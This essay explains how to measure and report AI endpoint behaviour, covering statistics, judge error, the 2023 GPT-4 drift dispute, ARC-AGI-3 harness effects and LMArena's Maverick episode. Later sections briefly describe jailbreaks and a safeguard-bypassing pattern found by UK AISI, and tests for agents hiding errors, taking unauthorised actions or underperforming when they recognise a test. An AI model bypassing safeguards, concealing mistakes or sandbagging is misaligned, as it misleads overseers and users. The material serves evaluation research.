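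Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets: 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They measured the consistency of each task's outcomes as

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, so agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability, which also includes robustness to rewording and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

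Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that testers should always run each task several times, and that nobody should present the result of a single run as proof of a reliable capability. I think the case is strong for any claim that an agent can be left to work alone. The study had 14 models when the comment was sent to NIST in March, but its measurements are less general than the recommendation, since they come from two sets of tasks with one harness for each.

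Five runs also provide little information about any single task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five may have a true success rate as low as 55%, because an agent with that rate would still succeed all five times with probability $0.55^5$, or about 5%. The average over many tasks is much more informative. Five runs on one afternoon measure only the residual variance, so a claim that an agent is reliable from week to week needs runs in different weeks.

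### Rare failures and hand-picked prompts

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

The test can easily miss lower rates. A service that gives 200 unsafe answers to 100,000 such questions a day, a rate of 0.2%, would have a 55% chance of showing no failures in the test. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

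The trials must be independent. If the 300 responses came from 30 prompts sent ten times each, and each prompt nearly always gets the same kind of answer, the team has only about 30 trials' worth of information. It can then rule out only rates above about 10%. Prompts all sent on one day, however many there are, could also miss a fault that occurs only on certain days.

These calculations also require prompts that represent some population of requests. People who test safeguards instead choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble. If 40 of 200 such prompts get a harmful answer, the tester has shown that the endpoint can give harmful answers and has 40 examples to study. But she can't say that ordinary users get harmful answers 20% of the time, because the figure depends on how she chose the prompts. To estimate that rate, she would need a random sample of ordinary users' requests, or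 at least a way to weight her prompts by how often people send similar ones.

ISED asks evaluators to say whether a result describes a single attempt or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of different ways. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same endpoint could therefore be acceptable for a parent with one question but not against a determined attacker.

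### Comparing two endpoints

Two scores' confidence intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better, so the common practice of checking for overlap is a poor general rule. In ISED's example, one model scores 83 out of 100 and another scores 87, which is too small a difference to mean much. If the scores were 830 and 870 out of 1,000, the intervals would be 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, which overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 7 points, even if each model had a different set of questions, so the second model is probably better.

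The tester can detect smaller differences by sending both endpoints the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one. This is a paired analysis, and it helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \; \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $K$ is the number of answers to each prompt. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the residual variances of the two endpoints, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between their success rates varies across prompts. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is 7.85. The table shows how many prompts each endpoint needs for a 5-point difference, assuming evenly spread success rates and, for the shared prompts, a correlation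 of 0.5 between the endpoints.

| | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each endpoint | 1,570 | 630 |
| Same prompts for both | 1,310 | 370 |

Pairing helps little here when each endpoint answers only once, because most of the noise comes from the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and also found that, once the prompts are paired, random variation in the answers is typically larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference needs to be 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test, 8 points in a paired test, and 2 to 4 points in a paired test that averages over many answers.

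The tester should pair the timing too. Running one endpoint on Monday and the other on Tuesday mixes any difference between the days into the difference between the endpoints. If each endpoint has a day-to-day standard deviation of 3 points, this alone gives the comparison a standard error of 4.2 points. The tester can interleave the runs by sending each prompt to both endpoints within a few minutes, in random order. This cancels the effect of problems common to both, such as a slow network or a change in the hosted judge. A problem at only one provider on a given day would still distort the comparison, so the tester also needs several days.

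A claim that two endpoints perform equally well needs its own test, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets equivalence bounds in advance to define the largest difference that counts as negligible. If the bound is 3 points and the interval for the difference runs from −2 to +2, the tester can claim equivalence. If the interval runs from −3 to +5, she can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. The method also compares two samples from the same model. A procedure that often finds a difference between those samples is faulty and too unreliable to compare different models.

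### Testing many things at once

Comparing every pair among eight endpoints takes 28 comparisons. If all eight were equally good and each comparison had a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two comparisons would still show a significant difference on average. A report that mentioned only those would look convincing even though the differences were false alarms.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for the total number, including those a user might prefer not to report. It offers two correction methods. Holm's method sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result. With 28 comparisons, it checks the smallest against 0.05/28, the next against 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg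 method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Holm's method suits a public claim that one company's model is less safe than another's, since a single error could do real damage. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a first search through hundreds of prompts to find those that deserve a closer look.

The same problem arises when a team tries several languages, definitions of "unsafe" or patient subgroups and then reports the most striking result. Writing down the main comparison before collecting data takes little effort and avoids most of the problem.

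### Judges that make mistakes

An automated judge can change a rate far more than sampling error does. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $t$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is

$$q = \theta t + (1 - \theta) f \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose 2% of answers are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 6.7% of all answers, more than three times the true rate. Collecting more answers would narrow the confidence interval around 6.7% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

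If the team knows $t$ and $f$, it can work back to 2%. It has to estimate them by having people label some of the same answers, and small errors in those estimates matter when failures are rare. If the team thinks $f$ is 4% when it is 5%, its corrected rate is 3.1% instead of 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by both experts and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit. The test allows for uncertainty in $t$ and $f$, so the risk of wrongly concluding that a model is under the limit stays controlled.

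A judge's random errors are a smaller problem than its consistent ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that asking three models for new responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation as running its panel of judges again, so extra money was better spent on new responses. But running the same judges again can't reveal a mistake they make every time. Messing also looked at variation from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions, which most error estimates leave out. In his safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

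### Refusals and failed calls

Some requests produce no answer to score. The team should treat refusals and failed calls separately, because a refusal is a response from the endpoint, while a timeout doesn't show how the endpoint would have responded.

Suppose that 16 of the medical team's 300 requests had ended in refusals and 12 in timeouts, with 27 unsafe answers and 245 safe ones. The unsafe share is 9% of all requests and 9.9% of the answers received. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so the team should give all four counts. It can also calculate the possible range for the unsafe share of all requests, from 9% if all 12 missing answers were safe to 13% if all were unsafe. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why the calls failed. Assuming they failed at random is often wrong, because long and difficult answers are more likely to time out.

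GardenBench counts any answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of tasks and had an average accuracy of 60%, so its accuracy on the tasks it finished was roughly 65%. The 60% figure is fair for someone who wants a quick answer, but it understates what the model can do with more time.

Leaving out failed runs can make a service look steadier than it is. Diefenbacher and colleagues included only successful runs when they compared GPT-4.1's results over five days, so the Monday average leaves out five failed runs. If the model was performing worse during those runs, that average is too favourable. Automatic retries can have the same effect, because a harness that keeps trying until it gets an answer records only the successful attempts. A team can avoid this by fixing the number of retries before it starts, logging every attempt, and reporting how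 often the first attempt failed.

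## Which claims can live measurements support?

The 27 unsafe answers the medical team received to its 300 questions could be cited for very different claims, such as "This endpoint told us to give a four-year-old twice the safe dose" or "The provider cut corners on children's safety." Collecting more answers would help support some of these claims but not others, because a test's outputs can't by themselves show what ordinary users receive or what a company intended.

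The table lists eight kinds of claim, roughly from least to most demanding. E and F are endpoints, and the examples use invented figures.

| Claim | Least evidence that suffices | What would defeat it | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened once | One complete saved exchange, with the endpoint, date and settings | An edited record, or earlier instructions that the record leaves out | "On 4 March, E recommended twice the safe dose in reply to this question." |
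| It happens at rate r on these prompts in this window | Every response to a fixed set of prompts, a scoring rule and an interval | Discarded runs, an unreliable judge, or a change in E during the test | "E gave unsafe answers to 27 of our 300 questions between 3 and 7 March." |
| E does it more than F | The same prompts, scoring and comparable set-up at the same time, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero | A setting or scoring rule that favours one of them | "On these 300 questions, E gave 27 unsafe answers and F gave 12." |
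| It has increased | The same test and judge on both dates, and a measure of how much repeat runs vary | A new judge or harness, or normal variation between days | "The unsafe share rose from 9% in March to 15% in June, more than repeat runs varied." |
| Ordinary users meet it | The product people use, with its default settings, and a random sample of what they ask | Prompts that the testers picked to cause trouble, or a test of the API alone | "In E's free app, 4% of answers to a random sample of parents' questions were unsafe." |
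| The model cannot do X | Failure on solvable tasks with the strongest credible harness, tools and budget, and no refusals | One genuine success, or scores that still rise with the budget | "The model solved none of the 50 tasks with this harness and budget." |
| The model does not do X | Many independent trials in the stated conditions, with no case of X | One case of X, or conditions unlike those in the claim | "We saw no case in 3,000 trials, so the rate is probably below 0.1%." |
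| The provider caused or intended it | For cause, the provider's records or a test that changes only the suspected cause; for intent, evidence of its reasons | Another explanation that would produce the same outputs | "E's answers changed on 12 June. We don't know why." |

The order is only rough, because a provider's admission can establish the cause of a fault that outsiders never measured, as Anthropic's account of its routing bug did.

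### One wrong answer and a rate of wrong answers

On 25 January 2024, testers asked GPT-4 whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to a polling place in Texas. The answer was yes, with the added claim that Texas law doesn't prohibit political clothing at the polls. Texas is one of 21 states that ban campaign clothing there, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Readers know the model, the date and the answer, and they can look up the law, so the claim that GPT-4 gave this wrong answer that day is secure. Correct answers on other days wouldn't refute it, and would matter only to a claim about how often GPT-4 gets such questions wrong.

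The testers belonged to the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that more than 40 election officials and other experts rated answers from five models and judged half of the answers inaccurate. The group published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check the count.

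The 130 answers average about 26 per model. A model that got half of 26 wrong could have an error rate anywhere from 32% to 68% on similar questions. The finding that Gemini, Mixtral and Llama 2 did worst is therefore much less certain than the overall figure.

A rate also depends on what counts as a failure. When one model referred voters to vote.org, the experts rated the answer inaccurate because the site isn't an official source, but someone else might have called it helpful. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The same study could therefore be reported as showing that chatbots fail on 90% of election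 questions or that they get about a third of them wrong.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's models had become worse at identifying primes, although the figures in its own article showed GPT-3.5 improving. Other headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

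In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out a flaw in a test of whether models can identify prime numbers. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, though neither can tell a prime from any other number.

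Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so the last digit didn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime as well, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

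Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows, on the assumption that half of the new set was composite and that the results on primes stayed the same.

| Test set | GPT-4, March version | GPT-4, June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
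| Composites only (calculated) | 70% | 99.8% |

The June version's results are close to those of a model that always says "no". The March version did better, but a model could score 84% on this test with little mathematics. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. Chen and colleagues report that the March version recognised such numbers correctly. If the composites were drawn at random from that range, a model that rejected numbers divisible by 2 or 5 and called the rest prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but the score alone doesn't show that it could do more.

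Still, the fall from 84% to 51% was a real loss for anyone who used this prompt. The March answers contained some information about whether a number was prime, and the June answers contained almost none.

The two teams disagreed even about a single answer. When Chen and colleagues asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139, wrote that it would check them, and concluded that 19997 is prime. They describe these as correct reasoning steps and note that on another attempt the model went through the possible factors one by one. Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to check, because it listed the factors without dividing 19997 by any of them. They accept that some cases are unclear, such as when a model asserts that each factor fails but gives no remainders. Results on the harder composites are better evidence than the wording of the answers, since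 a model that did the divisions would have got those numbers right.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a model can do, and behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and happens once per model. Developers then regularly adjust the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of extra training. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's capabilities to stay largely the same while its behaviour shifted, and found nothing in the study to suggest otherwise.

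This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 kept its capabilities. It rests on how developers usually train models, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that fine-tuning can suppress a capability as well as bring one out.

The revised study has a more informative test, on happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step working, GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% in the March version to 32.0% in the June version. When the prompt did ask for it, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The June version didn't follow the instruction, and its responses averaged 10 characters, compared with more than 2,000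 for the March version.

GPT-4 had therefore stopped writing out the working that made it accurate, but it was no worse at answering immediately. To claim that it could no longer do the working, a tester would have to ask for the working in many other ways and see GPT-4 fail.

The programming test shows the same problem with scoring. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and told them to return only code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When they removed the marks, the share rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that gain could be due to chance. But a reader who saw only the first result would probably have thought that GPT-4 had become much worse at programming.

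On another test, a strict format requirement made GPT-4 appear to improve. Chen and colleagues connected the model to a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions and accepts replies only in a fixed format. GPT-4's share of correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program rejected it because it was in the wrong format.

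The researchers answered their critics partly with this new analysis. They still held that GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, and they attributed part of the change to a decline in how well it followed instructions. Some of their evidence for that decline is strong. When they told the model not to apologise or call itself an AI model, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. A larger fall, from 99.5% to 0.5%, is less convincing because it came from a test that told the model to answer yes or no in square brackets. The June version did so but wrote "Yes" with a capital letter, which the researchers counted as a failure.

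James Zou, one of the three, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Another, Matei Zaharia, confirmed that they weren't accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading GPT-4.

The study also compared two declared snapshots that OpenAI offered through its API at the same time. It therefore supports the claim that one named version behaved differently from another, but it isn't evidence of a silent change. With only two points, it can't show a trend either. A user of an alias could still have experienced the change without choosing a new version, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this can break products whether or not the underlying capability remains.

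A claim that a model has changed needs a baseline showing how much answers vary when the same version is run twice. Chen and colleagues measured this for one of their other tests, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's March and June versions differed on 27% of answers, while repeat runs of the same version differed on 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the difference between the versions.

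An accurate sentence about the original result might be: "On 500 prime numbers, with this prompt, GPT-4's March snapshot answered 'prime' 97.6% of the time and its June snapshot 2.4%." That sentence would have remained true after the results for composite numbers came in.

### Two scores for the same model on the same day

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI divides the claims that outside evaluators make into three groups and recommends a different set-up for each.

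- A capability claim says that a model can do a kind of task. The tester should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- A comparison claim says that one system does better than another. The tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses that she chose beforehand.
- A safeguard claim says how well a system's protections resist misuse. The tester should define the attacker and then try the strongest attack that such a person could credibly make.

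A set-up that suits a comparison can give a poor estimate of capability, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model doesn't lose the earlier part.

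| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Within each setting, the harness changed the score by 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

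ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with features its provider designed for it. It now publishes both results with labels. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but that sentence doesn't mention the harness.

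Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this without a caveat. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far ahead of Sol, but by about 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these settings matter. In its experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

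OpenAI recommends that other evaluators use these settings when they compare models. It has an obvious interest in doing so, since the settings raise its own models' scores. ARC Prize is a separate organisation, and its results for Astra show that the effect is real, but they don't show that OpenAI's settings are a fair basis for comparing its models with those of other companies. OpenAI's own playbook says that if each model runs in the harness that suits it best, the result should be labelled as a comparison of systems or of performance under strong elicitation.

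The conditions are easier to lose when a report replaces the score with a label. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the safety document released with the model. The card rated the model's persuasive ability as a "medium" risk. Repeating only that label would omit the card's findings that the model's text only marginally crossed the threshold for "medium" and that its voice stayed in the low-risk range.

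### With and without safeguards

Developers sometimes test a version of a model with its safeguards switched off, or one with so little refusal training that it almost never declines a request. They do this to find out what someone misusing the model could achieve by getting around its protections. The results can be good evidence of capability, but they describe a different system from the one the public gets.

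A test with the safeguards on has the opposite limitation. Samadi warns that readers may credit the model itself with safety that comes from the filters around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoids this problem for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. It reports how often the attacks succeeded with and without safeguards.

Outsiders usually can't switch off a provider's safeguards. If a live endpoint refuses to help with a dangerous task, they may not know whether the model could have helped. They can report that "the service refused all 50 requests", but not that "the model doesn't know how to do this".

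The strength of a claim about safeguards depends on the attacks used to test them. In UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, expert testers found one pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically and kept it in place after a block. A test that sent only plain requests would have missed this. OpenAI also warns that testers can overstate the danger by using a far larger budget than the attacker in question would have.

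According to a Google DeepMind report cited by Samadi, a defence can look stronger than it is if testers don't adapt their attacks to it. A low success rate for a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop someone who studies them and changes tactics.

### What ordinary users meet

The AI Democracy Projects tested its five models through their APIs, but most voters would use an app. Referring to the API service, Google's Tulsee Doshi told Quartz that companies had disclosed that these models may sometimes be inaccurate, and that Google regularly released improvements and controls for developers. The implied objection is that developers can add protections to products built on the API, which a test of the API alone would miss.

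That is a fair objection to the claim that voters get wrong answers half the time, but not to the narrower claim that the API returned inaccurate answers, which matters to anyone who builds a voting guide with it. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reports that the team ran the same questions through the same models again in mid-March and still found high rates of inaccurate answers. This makes it less likely that the January results were a one-off, but it is still evidence only about the API.

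A follow-up test used the free versions of four chatbots. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that ChatGPT and Claude didn't send users to reliable voting websites, although the companies had promised this in their policies. This answers part of the objection by showing that the products people used could fail too.

The follow-up can't show how often ordinary users would get inaccurate answers, because the testers asked each chatbot six questions, all chosen because they had already produced inaccurate answers. It also can't isolate the effect of the app, since the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5 while the January test had used GPT-4.

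In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much larger study of the consumer versions of AI assistants. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. Because the study used the consumer versions, a provider couldn't dismiss it as a test of an API that the public never sees.

The 45% and the election study's 50% don't show that apps are slightly more accurate than APIs, because the two studies used different questions and different definitions of a bad answer, and took place more than a year apart. To measure the effect of the app, a tester would have to send the same questions to a provider's app and API in the same week and score the answers in the same way.

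Neither figure is the share of all users who get a bad answer, because that share also depends on what people ask. Providers have records of real requests, which outsiders usually lack. Without those records, the strongest claim the evidence supports is "45% of the answers in this study had a significant problem".

### "Cannot" and "does not"

GPT-5.6 Sol at first failed the harder ARC-AGI-3 games, but a tester would have been wrong to conclude that it couldn't solve them. On the leaderboard for one of these games, no leading model had got past the first level. After OpenAI changed the settings to retain reasoning and use compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game.

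A larger token budget can also raise a model's score. In a UK AISI test of multi-step cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says that evaluators should present such a result as a lower bound on capability. A test better supports the claim that a model cannot do a task if scores have stopped rising with more effort and several good harnesses have all failed, though someone may still find a better method later.

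The tasks must also be possible. A missing file or a faulty scoring rule can make every model fail. People have solved all of ARC Prize's games, which is good evidence that such faults don't explain the models' failures there. The tester should also rule out refusals and deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises the test.

A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. An attack that costs $5 to try and works 2% of the time costs an average of $250 per success. A report that gives only the 98% failure rate could leave readers thinking that the attack is impractical.

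A single counterexample can disprove the claim "the model does not do X", but a run of trials without X can only put an upper limit on the rate of X under the test conditions. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that it was supposed to decline. The June version directly answered 5% of the questions when they were sent plainly and 31% when each was wrapped in a well-known jailbreak, a story that told the model to play an amoral chatbot. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 8% to 96%. The claim "GPT-3.5 rarely answers such questions" would have been roughly true of plain requests but badly misleading about a user who had found the jailbreak online.

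### Causes and intentions

In 2023, many users believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs. OpenAI denied it. The study by Chen and colleagues couldn't show who was right, because several causes could have produced the same answers.

Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that training to make GPT-4 safer might have had side effects on other tasks. Kapoor suspected that the fine-tuning data after March had contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed the model's default guess. Neither explanation requires that anyone intended to make GPT-4 worse at mathematics. Some complaints may have had no cause inside the model, since people notice more of a chatbot's limits as they use it more.

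OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved. That makes an unintended side effect plausible, but it doesn't show what caused the prime-number result.

Outsiders usually can't run a controlled experiment on a closed model, so to establish a cause they need records of what the provider changed. It helps if the date of the provider's change matches the date the outputs changed, especially if the provider announced a specific change that would produce the effect. For example, Together AI announced the replacement of a Mistral model, which explained both when the outputs changed and why.

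Claims about intent need evidence about the people involved. For example, sending Grok more questions could not have shown whether an xAI employee had edited the model's system prompt without approval. Outsiders would have needed internal messages, approval records or testimony. A researcher without any of these can report the behaviour and ask the provider to explain it.

### Claims about a model's tendencies

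OpenAI's three groups leave out claims about what a model tends to do without being pushed, such as flatter its users, hide its mistakes or exceed its instructions. In a footnote, OpenAI says that the playbook doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate these claims. It adds that a harness that lets a model work longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear.

Methods for testing capabilities are poorly suited to claims about tendencies. A tester who tries hard to make a model lie may show that it can lie, but this is weak evidence of how often it lies to a customer who asks an ordinary question. To measure a tendency, the tester needs realistic situations in which the model could behave either way and the prompt does not push it towards one answer.

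An evaluator also has to count how many opportunities an agent had to misbehave. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step. The chance of at least one such action is 0.3% over a three-step task, but $1 - 0.999^{300}$, or about 26%, over 300 steps. The chance per step is the same in both cases, so a rate per task would make the agent look far worse in a harness that allows longer work. The rate per task still matters to a customer with a long job, so the evaluator should report both rates.

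The wording of a test can also create an apparent tendency. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 1,506 opinion questions from public polls and told it to pick the best single option for each. The March version gave an opinion on 97.6% of them and the June version on 22.1%. This is strong evidence that the later version gave fewer opinions in that format. To support the claim that it had become reluctant to express opinions in general, researchers would need to test it with open questions, different wordings and longer conversations.

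Suppose a tester thinks that a customer-service agent tends to hide its mistakes. She could give it 300 tasks in which it makes an error that nobody else would notice, and another 300 that are the same except that the customer can already see the error, then check whether each final report mentions it. If the agent leaves the error out of 66 reports in the first set and 9 in the second, its omissions are related to whether anyone else would notice the error. Similar numbers in both sets would suggest that it simply writes incomplete reports.

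The tester could then write: "In these tasks, the agent left out its error 22% of the time when the customer couldn't see it and 3% when the customer could." She shouldn't write that the agent wants to deceive people, because the test measured what the agent reported, not why. To extend the finding to real customers, she would need to know how often they give the agent tasks like these and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

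## Can a provider treat a tester differently from an ordinary user?

A model may behave differently for a tester than for customers, for any of three reasons. The provider may supply a special version of the model for the test. The provider's systems may recognise the tester's requests and handle them differently. Or the model may respond to signs of a test in the prompt, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

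### The Maverick that the public couldn't download

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 a version of Meta's new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but many users assumed it was the public release. They then noticed that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site.

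Meta told The Verge that it had entered a chat-optimised version and that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this reply somewhat evasive but adds that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its policies and added the released version to the ranking. According to The Decoder (2025), it also published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. A user's post of 11 April, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put the released version in 32nd place.

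The model did earn second place, but the public couldn't download it. Readers couldn't tell from the word "experimental" that Meta had tuned the model for the kind of vote that decided the ranking.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena had let a few providers test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Using data from 2 million contests, the paper identified 27 private Meta models on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release. It also found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could reach through the API.

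Private testing can inflate a published score even if every version tested is equally good. Suppose a provider privately tests 27 identical models, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. If the provider publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 20 points too high by chance alone.

LMArena called the researchers' framing misleading. In a reply quoted in an article on the Nexa mailing list, it said it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases, so providers can't report their best private result. Maverick had been an exception. If the published score comes from new votes after the provider has made its choice, the 20 points gained by luck should disappear. But the provider will still have chosen the version that Arena voters like best, which may not be the best one for a hospital or a programmer.

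Providers can also train on data from the test itself. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test set from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that such data can help a model on this kind of test, but not that any particular company used it this way.

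Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and also that Cohere entered private variants as part of the study. They ask LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to a small number of private versions, perhaps three at a time.

### Auditing a company that knows the questions

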